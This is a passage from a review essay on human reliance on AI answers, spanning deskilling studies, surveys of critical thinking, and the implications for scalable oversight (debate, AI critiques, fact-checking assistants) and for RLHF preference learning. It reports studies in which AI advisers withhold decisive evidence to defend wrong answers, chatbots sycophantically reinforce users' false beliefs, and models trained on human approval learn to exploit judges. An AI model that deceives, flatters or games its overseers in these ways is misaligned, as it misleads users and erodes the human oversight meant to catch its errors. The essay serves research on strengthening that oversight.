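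Users who refined the AI's work over several exchanges questioned its reasoning more often than those who accepted the first response (17.9% compared with 3.2%). Anthropic therefore advises people to stay in the conversation. But the doubt may have caused the longer exchanges, since someone who doubts an answer will naturally keep discussing it.

### Recording the whole screen

Recording everything on a person's screen would capture some of what chat logs miss. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, did this with 40 freelance developers, who built small web applications using whatever AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. For each step in which a developer used AI, GPT-5.2 estimated how many steps an average person would have needed to do the same thing without it. If the work took *n* steps with AI and would have taken *m* without, then

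**offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m**

A developer who took 150 steps, and would have needed 250 alone, scores 0.4.

The average was 0.45 for developers who had one hour and 0.31 for those who had four (p = 0.018). Padmakumar and colleagues expected this, because earlier studies had found that people rely on tools more under time pressure. Simpler measures did not differ significantly between the two groups, and the researchers conclude that counts of AI use and self-reports are less sensitive to reliance.

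The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The share of code that came from AI was nearly three times as high in the one-hour group (15% compared with 5%). With 20 people per group, a difference that large can still miss statistical significance, as this one did (p = 0.072). Another simple measure, the share of steps that involved AI, did differ significantly (16% compared with 10%, p = 0.03). The self-reports came from a questionnaire about how demanding the task felt. A rushed task can feel demanding however much AI someone uses, so these reports don't show that people misjudge how much they rely on AI.

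The score also counts the steps the AI saved rather than the thinking it saved. An AI that fills in fifty lines of routine code may save more steps than one that chooses the design. Developers with higher scores understood their finished code slightly less well, but the correlation was only −0.15, which could easily be chance with 40 people. It reaches −0.44 without the roughly 30% of participants who had both high scores and good understanding. Some of that group said they had used the AI for features they didn't know how to build, so they may have been learning from it.

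### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that AI weakens a skill people already have comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of the doctor's performance.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. After that, the AI was on some days and off others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on days when it was off in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, did both sets of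 examinations.

| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Median age of patients | 62 | 59 |
| Male patients | 38.0% | 45.4% |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). Something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop, because the comparison was not randomised.

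The change in patients probably doesn't explain the drop in detection. The later group was younger, which lowers the expected number of adenomas, but it also contained more men, which raises it. When the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%, slightly more than the 27% before adjustment. But the adjustment is incomplete, because the reasons for the examinations also changed, and the reason was unknown for more than a third of patients.

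Workload is a more serious objection. In the later period the doctors also did 734 examinations with AI, so their total rose 74%, from 795 to 1,382. The researchers left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the AI arrived, to let doctors get used to it. Counting those, the number may have more than doubled. If the doctors had fuller days, they may have missed more because they were tired or hurried. This remains a suspicion, because the totals don't show how many examinations each doctor did per day.

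According to The Hospitalist, the researchers said the fall was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates, and they took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. But some centres will have started high partly by luck, and their rates would tend to fall back whether or not they introduced AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI. A larger trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less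 experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was almost the same as their first, so they neither lost skill nor clearly gained any.

The two studies may not contradict each other. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so any they missed were probably smaller or less advanced. The Norwegian trial counted only growths of at least 5 mm, so it would not have shown whether doctors had started missing smaller ones. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using the AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors kept switching between days with it and days without. Doctors who are used to a marker appearing on the screen may search less carefully on days without one and recover once they know it is gone for good, which would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of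 skill.

Two smaller pieces of evidence are also reassuring. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors and found that those trained with AI did better when they later worked independently. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets that study as a sign that doctors learn from the AI over time. The Polish result is therefore a reason to monitor doctors who use AI, but it does not establish that AI makes them worse.

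### Maths problems before and after ChatGPT

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* treats the release of ChatGPT as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that made AI help available for some tasks and not others. Students on ALEKS, an online maths platform, do word problems, which they can paste into a chatbot in seconds, and graph problems, which require them to read and adjust a plot on the screen. Anything that affected all maths work equally, such as a weaker cohort, should have changed the results for both types of problem.

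Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The drop was 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with almost no change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. This pattern fits AI use, since older students do more of their work unsupervised.

College placement tests provide a further check, because some students take them under supervision and others at home.

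| Change on word problems, relative to graph problems | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | No detectable change | −12% |
| Odds of a correct answer | −25% | +85% |

Students did not get faster at word problems under supervision, so the time they saved elsewhere almost certainly came from outside help rather than from greater skill. The 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer means that if 60% of students used to get a question right, about 53% would now. With the margin of error, the true fall in odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

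The paper argues that only AI could have made scores fall under supervision and rise without it, but two separate causes could also produce that pattern. Students who copy answers from a chatbot at home would raise the unsupervised scores, whatever they had learned. The supervised scores could have fallen for another reason, such as students reading less well than earlier cohorts, which would hurt them more on word problems than on graphs. The higher scores at home are strong evidence that students use AI in tests, but only weak evidence that using AI while studying lowered the supervised scores.

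The researchers also couldn't observe AI use directly. Because the study times and test scores come from different groups of students, nobody can check whether those who rushed their homework were the ones who later failed. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform.

ChatGPT spread gradually, which makes its effects hard to separate from other trends. Outages, bans and the arrival of AI summaries in search results could provide sharper tests because they change people's access suddenly. But researchers would need to measure reasoning or checking rather than output, since programmers might write less code during an outage only because typing it themselves takes longer.

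### What people report about their own thinking

Surveys fairly consistently link AI use, or confidence in AI, with less thinking. *PAUSE* reports that in a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues (2025), those with more confidence in generative AI did less critical thinking. The workers' tasks also shifted from solving problems to verifying and combining AI output. In Gerlich's (2025) study of 666 people, heavier users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking, especially if they were young.

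*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. The students rated statements about their trust in AI, how routinely they used it, and how they approached their coursework. In the researchers' model, a student whose AI use was one standard deviation above average was 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need to understand things. Students who trusted AI more also used it more. More experience with AI did not seem to protect them.

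Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that routine use weakens students' habits of thought, which leads them to use AI even more. But they surveyed students only once, so their data fit the reverse explanation equally well, that students who never much liked thinking things through turn to AI more. One of Shaw and Nave's experiments supports this reverse explanation. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking opened the chatbot less often, and a few minutes with a chatbot could hardly have created that preference. Gerlich attributes the link between AI use and critical thinking to cognitive offloading, but this kind of analysis assumes an order of events and can't establish it.

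A second problem is shared-method bias, which arises when the same people answer questions about both the supposed cause and effect. A student who wants to appear diligent may understate her use of AI and overstate how much she reflects. If enough students do this, the survey will show a negative link even if AI has no effect. A habit of agreeing with every statement would instead hide a real negative link.

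Choudhuri and colleagues ran two standard checks for this bias and concluded that it wasn't a concern. In one, a single underlying factor explained 26.6% of the variation in students' answers, well below the usual limit of 50%. But if the wish to look diligent explained only a fifth of the variation in each of two scales, it would by itself produce a correlation of −0.2 between them, about the size of the reported link between AI use and the need to understand. The scales for trust in AI and for reflection also overlapped heavily, scoring 0.84 on an index where 0.90 means two scales may be measuring the same thing.

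Testing people's reasoning instead of asking them about it is one way to avoid shared-method bias. In *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people seven short puzzles, including the bat-and-ball problem. Those who said AI had made them less patient with hard problems tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.36. With so few people, the true figure could be from about −0.68 to slightly above zero. Another possible explanation for the correlation is that people who are bad at puzzles lose patience with them and blame AI.

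### How well people know their own habits

People's reports of how they use AI can be inaccurate. In the experiment at Middlebury College, Contractor and Reyes compared what students said they had used ChatGPT for with their conversation logs. The logs showed 29% of the students with access using it to draft text, but only 17% reported doing so. The figures were 23% and 14% for editing, and 56% and 46% for asking for explanations. An AI model classified the logs and may have counted some requests as drafting that the students wouldn't have. Still, students under-reported drafting and editing, which they might feel less comfortable admitting, by a larger proportion than asking for explanations.

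*Faster Completion, Less Learning* describes an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who had clearly used AI for their coursework denied it. They presumably knew they had used it, so their denials reflect dishonesty more than a lack of self-knowledge. Underreporting can also hide changes over time. Large surveys find that about as many high-school students admit to cheating as before ChatGPT, even though the time they spend on word problems has dropped by nearly a third.

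Measuring how hard people think by asking them is even harder, because they may not notice the thinking they skipped, such as looking for objections to a plausible answer. Researchers have developed questionnaires for dependence on AI, including the 22-item AI Dependence Scale, but careful wording can't help people report what they never noticed. *PAUSE* asks how often people did specific things in the last two weeks, which is easier to answer than whether they are critical thinkers. It also includes a short passage with a flaw to find. Its developer describes it as an aid to reflection and has not tested whether its scores are accurate.

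### Agreement with the experiments, and what remains unknown

The evidence from everyday use agrees best with the experiments on learning. Students' weaker results on supervised word problems fit the field experiment in Turkish schools, where practising with an ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores. In both cases, the AI could do exactly the work that the test later required. The school experiment also makes it more plausible that AI use caused the pattern in the ALEKS data.

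The logs also support the experiments on sycophancy. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for reality distortion, the AI usually agreed with what the user already believed and rarely invented anything. In the experiments, people became surer of their views after talking to an agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased. This would explain why users in the logs rated such conversations well. The false beliefs in the logs often grew more elaborate over dozens of exchanges, while the conversations in most experiments were much shorter.

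The field evidence can't show how often wrong AI answers replace people's own correct ones, because people rarely write down their own answer before they ask a chatbot. The records also don't show what people did with the effort they saved. A platform would record the same thing whether a student who rushed through her word problems spent the extra time on a harder course or on her phone.

Records of everyday use show even less about how well people revise their beliefs. Sharma and colleagues could recognise a distorted belief when someone became convinced that intelligence agencies were watching her. But if a chatbot persuades someone that her back pain is probably harmless, the log shows that she changed her mind, not whether she had good reason to or is now too sure.

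## What the evidence means for human oversight of AI

AI companies pay people to judge their models' outputs, and use the judgments to train the models and to look for harmful behaviour. Under scalable oversight, another AI usually helps these people judge. If they simply adopt its verdict, as many participants in the experiments did with the chatbots' answers, the company will record an AI's opinion as a human one.

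Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that researchers should find out how well people judge before relying on them. They focused on debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, and expected it to amplify the judge's strengths or weaknesses. They expected debate to improve the judgment of a biased person who corrects herself once the bias is revealed, but to worsen the judgment of someone who gladly accepts bad arguments for what she already believes, because the AIs would learn to give her such arguments. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works only when the judge's ability is above some threshold. They didn't know whether most people are above it, and thought the answer might vary by question.

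### What the judge has to do

The simplest form of help is a written critique. A reviewer gets a question and a model's answer, such as a program that should open files only from one folder. A second model lists possible problems, attaching each to a line of the program. The reviewer decides which problems are real, deletes or rewrites the rest, adds any that the second model missed, and rates the answer.

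This assumes that she can recognise a real flaw when someone points it out, dismiss an invented one, and keep looking for flaws that nobody has pointed out. The last assumption is the weakest. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024), paid reviewers who typically had five years' experience with the programming language received AI critiques. They often deleted the AI's comments but less often added their own. With the AI, they caught about as many bugs as it caught alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they mainly removed false alarms. In an earlier experiment, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people found more flaws when they had AI critiques, and edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. They may have edited so few because the critiques were good, or because they accepted them without much thought.

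In a debate, each AI defends a different answer and attacks the other's. Irving and Askell imagine two AIs advising a judge on her holiday, one suggesting Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can decide which points hold up without having to think of the passport problem herself.

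Debate relies on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. For that to hold, the judge must be able to follow arguments she couldn't have produced, check at least a few facts, and give up a belief when it loses the debate. She must also understand the question. When Irving and Askell tried an informal debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson who was present throughout misunderstood the question and picked the liar as a result. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so didn't correct it.

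A judge can also break a task into parts. If an AI concludes that a medicine is safe, she can ask which trials it relied on, how many patients they included and how many fell ill, then check those answers and judge the conclusion by the results. This assumes that the question divides into parts she can check, and that she asks about the parts that contain any mistake. Her own errors also add up. If she wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, she will reject about 40% of sound answers that have ten steps. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore bases its mathematical guarantees on two rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Researchers can learn the second rate only by testing people.

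*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines debate with decomposition for judges who can't follow a full debate. The AIs work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check.

### Nine reviewers and one assistant

If one reviewer is unreliable, a company can ask several and take a vote. Suppose nine people are each right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least five of them are. There are 126 ways to choose which five are right, 84 ways to choose six, and so on, so the chance is

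**126 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴ + 84 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3³ + 36 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3² + 9 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3 + 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.90**

If all nine reviewers copy the same assistant, which is also right 70% of the time, they are all right or all wrong together. The majority is then right 70% of the time, and ninety reviewers would do no better. The result is the same if only five copy it, because the other four can never outvote them. If four copy it, the majority is right about 75% of the time, so most of the benefit of voting is still lost.

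Voting can also make judgments less accurate, as Irving and Askell note. If a type of question misleads people so that each is right only 30% of the time, a majority vote of nine independent judges will be right only 10% of the time.

Replacing some of the people with a second AI is unlikely to restore independence. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared the mistakes of two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini, and of three-person panels on thousands of safety-related questions. The two models' mistakes had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's and a human panel's. On 12.7% of all the questions, Sonnet was wrong and the unaided panels were right. An overseer can improve on Sonnet's answers only on questions like these, so help that makes overseers agree with Sonnet removes the benefit of having them.

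### One adviser or two

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports the kind of experiment that Irving and Askell had asked for, with people playing the AIs. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. The debaters could read the stories and showed the judges short quotations, which software verified as genuine. In other sessions, which researchers call consultancy, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the adviser. Someone deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in much the same position as that judge.

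Judges chose the right answer after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). When the single adviser in a consultancy defended the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time. In about half of the consultancies they got wrong, judges failed to make the adviser reveal the decisive passage, which an opponent in a debate could have quoted. But debates also need an attentive judge. In 38% of the debates that judges got wrong, they missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% they stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

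Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the adviser. Judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), probably because it was bad at deceiving them. That protection may not last as models become more persuasive. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and a model picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser (consultancy) and 60% with neither. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, an adviser defending the wrong answer had withheld the key evidence. Since judges got 22% of all consultancies wrong, they can't have been right much more than two-thirds of the time when the adviser defended the wrong answer. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive models made the judges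 more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

Few people have opinions about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about Covid-19 instead. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical of them. Everyone judged a claim true or false, then either questioned two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser, and judged it again. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. The single adviser barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%, but that average hides two large effects in opposite directions:

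| | Adviser was right | Adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judges right before the conversation | 62% | 61% |
| Judges right afterwards | 84% | 37% |
| Correct first verdicts that judges kept | 90% | 49% |
| Wrong first verdicts that judges corrected | 75% | 19% |

The adviser arguing for the wrong answer led judges to abandon half of their correct answers. Judges also corrected some of their own mistakes despite its advice, so the net loss was about 23 correct answers per 100 conversations, close to the 27 per 100 consultations in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Yet the judges did think before giving in. A session took about 11 minutes, and they had to question the adviser and justify their final verdict in writing. Making reviewers think longer may therefore not be enough if all their information comes from an AI that is arguing for the wrong answer.

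Debate's lead over the single adviser depends on the adviser being wrong half the time. By the table's figures, judges would have been more accurate on average with an adviser who was right more than about 70% of the time than they were with debate. But a company that wants people to catch its AI's mistakes should care more about the table's last column than about the average.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and scientific topics that few people know about. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while a single adviser left it near 50%. Guessing could explain part of this rise, because there were only two options and the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. If unsure judges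 had guessed again, their accuracy would have drifted from 41% towards 50%. A second group of judges is better evidence because they started at 52.0%, so guessing can't explain why they reached 63.0% after a debate. However, that rise was not significant once the researchers had corrected for the number of tests (p = 0.118).

These judges then discussed the debate with one another, which did not help (they were right 62.2% of the time afterwards). Carro and colleagues report larger gains from combining judges' separate verdicts by vote, but nearly all of the improvement came from the debate itself. The vote's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, when individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time. Giving confident judges more weight raised the vote's accuracy to 65.3%. Pooling verdicts helped Khan's judges more, raising their accuracy in debates from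 88% to between 95% and 98%, presumably because each of them was already far better than chance.

In the same paper, panels of AI judges did not become significantly more accurate just by growing from three members to seven. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when they contained different models with different personas, but it did not help when every member was a copy of the same model.

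### Evidence or a verdict

Reviewers can also use an AI that looks things up and reports what it found. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much of its work such an AI should show (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). Their raters checked sentences from Gemini's answers for factual accuracy. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers compared ten groups of raters on these 280 sentences. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's work.

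Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help, despite repeated warnings that it could be mistaken. Showing the search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict was the only kind of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Showing two opposing cases side by side, as in a one-round debate, made no detectable difference, and Jain and colleagues suspect that raters may have ignored them.

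Part of the benefit probably came from the quotations. An AI can find the right evidence but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a rater who sees only the evidence then has a good chance of reaching a better conclusion.

Shi and colleagues, another team led by Jain, tested two forms of help with 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. One form showed raters up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short justification. The other divided the task into parts, filled in those the AI was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. The table compares the panels' results with those of the DeepMind raters who saw only evidence.

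| Kind of help | Change when the AI was right | Accuracy alone when the AI was wrong | Accuracy with help when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (individual raters) | +8.0 points | 61.5% | 64.0% |
| Candidate answers (panels of three) | +7.3 points | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Task divided into parts (panels of three) | +11.5 points | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The panels' overall accuracy changed little: it was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with divided tasks. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would not notice that its reviewers had stopped correcting many of the AI's mistakes. In one set of tasks, panels working alone missed about 10% of unsafe plans, compared with 19% with candidate answers and 15% with divided tasks.

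Deference may not be the whole explanation. When the AI's favourite answer was wrong but another candidate was correct, raters who chose from the list picked the correct one only 11% of the time in a test about lying and 16% in a test about emotional conversations. They would have done better choosing at random. The raters didn't know which answer the AI preferred, so they can't have been deferring to its ranking. The wrong answer, or the justification the AI wrote for it, must have appealed to them as well.

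Dividing the task into parts left people with less to do than intended. On questions about different cultures, the AI filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the person to answer. People mostly reviewed answers the AI had already given, which is close to what dividing the task should avoid.

Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons don't establish cause. Their "AI wrong" category is also approximate, because it is based on answers the model gave separately, not on the advice raters saw. For two of the eight question sets, those answers came from a model that could search the web, which the assistant could not do. A fall of about 15 points with both kinds of help is still a serious warning for designers of such tools.

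### Will trained reviewers do better?

Most of the people who deferred to chatbots in experiments were amateurs with little at stake, and there are good reasons to expect professional reviewers to do better. Companies can train them and drop the careless ones. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept 21, who did well even though the AI was trying to persuade them. Practice also seems to help, since unaided accuracy in Jain's pool of raters rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last rounds. OpenAI's reviewers spent around fifty minutes on each answer and often rejected what the AI told them.

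Debate gives reviewers another advantage over ordinary chatbot users. Someone who reads a single fluent answer has to think of the objections herself, while in a debate the opposing side has a strong incentive to raise them. Even a judge who makes little effort will see at least some of the considerations she could have skipped if she had been given a single answer.

The evidence from specialists is less comforting, because pathologists shifted their estimates towards an AI's even when it was wrong. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, money and feedback reduced deference but didn't eliminate it. Practice didn't protect Jain's raters either. By the last round, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than working alone (p = 0.004). They had become better at the task, so the AI could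 mislead them on more questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that a rater whom the AI has "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer may always defer to it.

Laboratory judges who understood the set-up also had more reason to be suspicious than working reviewers do. In the debate experiments one side was always wrong, and in the consultancies the adviser was wrong half the time. An AI assistant at work may be wrong in only one case out of fifty. In Lijo's model of checking, a sensible reviewer spends much less time on each case when errors are that rare, and she has no warning of which case is wrong.

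Training therefore seems more likely to improve reviewers' baseline performance than to protect them against a convincing wrong verdict. What the AI shows them appears to matter more. The worry about crowding out applies most to reviewers who see a verdict with reasons, and least to those who see only evidence. Debate falls somewhere in between, since it has helped judges in several experiments but made no difference to Jain's raters.

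### How to test the judges

The most direct test of oversight is to plant errors in an AI's work and count how many the reviewers catch. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, describe each bug as if they had found it in a review, and check that an AI critic missed it at least one time in three. Experienced reviewers working alone caught substantially fewer of these bugs than AI critics did. A test of oversight should concentrate on errors that the AI assistant approves, because those show what the person adds. Researchers running such a test would randomly assign reviewers to work with or without the assistant.

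If people catch 37% of such errors alone and 21% with help, as Shi's panels did, an experiment would need about 120 planted errors in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The errors would have to be rare so that reviewers don't come to expect them. At one error in 50 items, each condition would need 6,000 reviewed items. An experiment that large is possible, since Shi and colleagues collected more than 35,000 judgments.

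Reviewers could also record a verdict before they see the AI's help, as Rahman's and Carro's judges did, to show when the help displaces their own answers. A randomly chosen group should skip this step, in case answering first changes how people use the help. A first verdict is of little use if the reviewer can't do the task at all. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) found that making AI judges answer first backfired on a task that neither of the two models could solve in three attempts. The better judge also varied with the task, and on one task it was the cheaper model. If people are similar, a reviewer who catches planted bugs may still be a poor judge of medical advice, so companies would need to test reviewers on each kind of work separately.

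A company could also switch the assistant off for a random tenth of each reviewer's work. Over several months, this would show whether reviewers were losing the ability to judge alone, and whether their mistakes were more alike when the assistant was on, and therefore how many separate opinions a panel of nine contains.

If trained reviewers caught as many of the assistant's errors when they used it as when they didn't, and their mistakes became no more alike, the laboratory results on surrender would be a poor guide to oversight. If they caught fewer errors with the assistant, the company could repeat the test, hiding the assistant's verdict and showing only the evidence.

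Planted errors can't represent every error that matters. Training an AI on human approval can raise approval faster than correctness, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) predicts that AIs trained through debate will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. The mistakes left after such training would tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice, so reviewers' scores on planted bugs could overstate how many of the AI's own mistakes they would catch.

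## What the evidence means for learning human preferences

If a reviewer approves a faulty program, somebody can find the fault later. Mistakes about what people want are harder to find because there is no correct answer to check against. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to tell his sister that he can't afford to attend her wedding. The developers show raters two replies and train the chatbot towards the one most of them prefer. If the raters took their choice from another AI, the developers are training on that AI's output instead of the raters' own preferences, and the ratings look the same as they would if the raters had chosen for themselves.

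### What each method asks of people

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. To get from choices to scores, they usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that the chance of someone choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are *a* and *b*, then

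**chance of choosing A = exp(a) ÷ (exp(a) + exp(b))**

where exp(*a*) is the number 2.718 raised to the power *a*. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives it a 73% chance. Developers run the formula backwards to get the scores from the choices:

**a − b = ln(share choosing A ÷ share choosing B)**

The right-hand side is the log-odds, which is zero when raters split evenly and positive when most of them choose A.

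This model allows for random mistakes, but otherwise assumes that choices reveal what people want. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that people also make systematic mistakes, such as being swayed by how a question is worded. They cite a proof that behaviour alone can't separate a person's preferences from her biases. A rater who picks B may like it, or she may have picked it because an assistant told her to.

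In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different approach, now known as assistance games. A person and a robot both work towards the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is. The robot therefore has a reason to watch her, ask questions and hold back while it is unsure. She has a reason to teach it, for example by doing a task in an unusually clear way even if that takes longer. The approach assumes she knows her goal and can show it through what she does.

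Other proposals are based on what people would want after reflection. The idea goes back to John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares her judgments about particular cases with her general principles and revises either until they fit together. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) would have an AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Paul Christiano has proposed an AI that takes the action its overseer would rate highest after considering it at length.

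| Method | What people must be able to do | When they must do it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Judge which answer is better by their own standards | While rating |
| Assistance games | Know their goals and act in ways that reveal them | Whenever they use the AI |
| Idealised reflection | Weigh reasons well enough for an AI to predict where more reflection would lead | When developers record or model their reasoning |

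An assistance game can go wrong without anyone noticing if the person's actions come from the AI's suggestions. Guingrich and colleagues imagine a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket, and he keeps shopping there. If he hadn't asked, he might have chosen Aldi, which is cheaper. An assistant that learns from his shopping would infer that he prefers upmarket shops, and he may not correct it because by then he may believe the same thing.

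### What copying does to the scores

Suppose 70% of raters would prefer answer A to answer B on reflection, but half of all raters copy an assistant that recommends B. Only the other half judge for themselves, so A gets 70% of half the votes, or 35%. The log-odds are then:

- without copying, ln(0.70 ÷ 0.30) = +0.85
- with copying, ln(0.35 ÷ 0.65) = −0.62

The reward model now ranks B above A, and training pushes the chatbot towards the answer that most people would reject. If a share *c* of raters copy, A gets 0.7 × (1 − *c*) of the votes, so the ranking flips once more than about 29% copy. Less copying is needed when opinion is closely divided. The threshold is about 9% if 55% of raters really prefer A, and about 44% if 90% of them do.

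Careless raters do less damage than raters who copy. If half the raters chose at random instead of copying, A would still get 60% of the votes. The log-odds would fall to +0.41, but the ranking would still be correct.

Collecting more ratings does not solve the problem. The margin of error on A's 35% is about 9 points either way with 100 ratings and about 1 point with 10,000, so the developers only become more confident in the wrong ranking. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues more generally that conditions shared by raters can make their judgments alike, as when several reviewers copy one assistant. It adds that training a chatbot to maximize the resulting scores can amplify the distortion, though it presents this kind of rater bias as a hypothesis to test.

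Copying also distorts the scores when the assistant recommends the answer people prefer. A would then get 85% of the votes, and the log-odds would double to +1.73. The ranking would still be right, but a question people disagree on would look almost settled, and the chatbot might stop presenting the other side.

The example assumes that the raters who copy want the same things as everyone else, which may be wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators with a favourable view of AI left more of the AI's wrong labels uncorrected, while those with an unfavourable view changed more labels, including some that were right. The independent judgments in a set of ratings may therefore come disproportionately from people who distrust AI, who may want different things from a chatbot than other raters do.

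### How often raters use AI

Estimates of how many online participants use AI run from 1% to over 80%, partly because they measure different things. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports a survey in which 34% of participants said they had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the sample was around 800 users of Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The share of answers written with AI could be much lower than 34%, because that figure includes everyone who had ever used AI this way.

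In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two websites in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged participants who repeatedly copied questions and pasted in answers, or who admitted using AI. These made up 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person. The higher figure may therefore reflect fraud more than ordinary people's habits.

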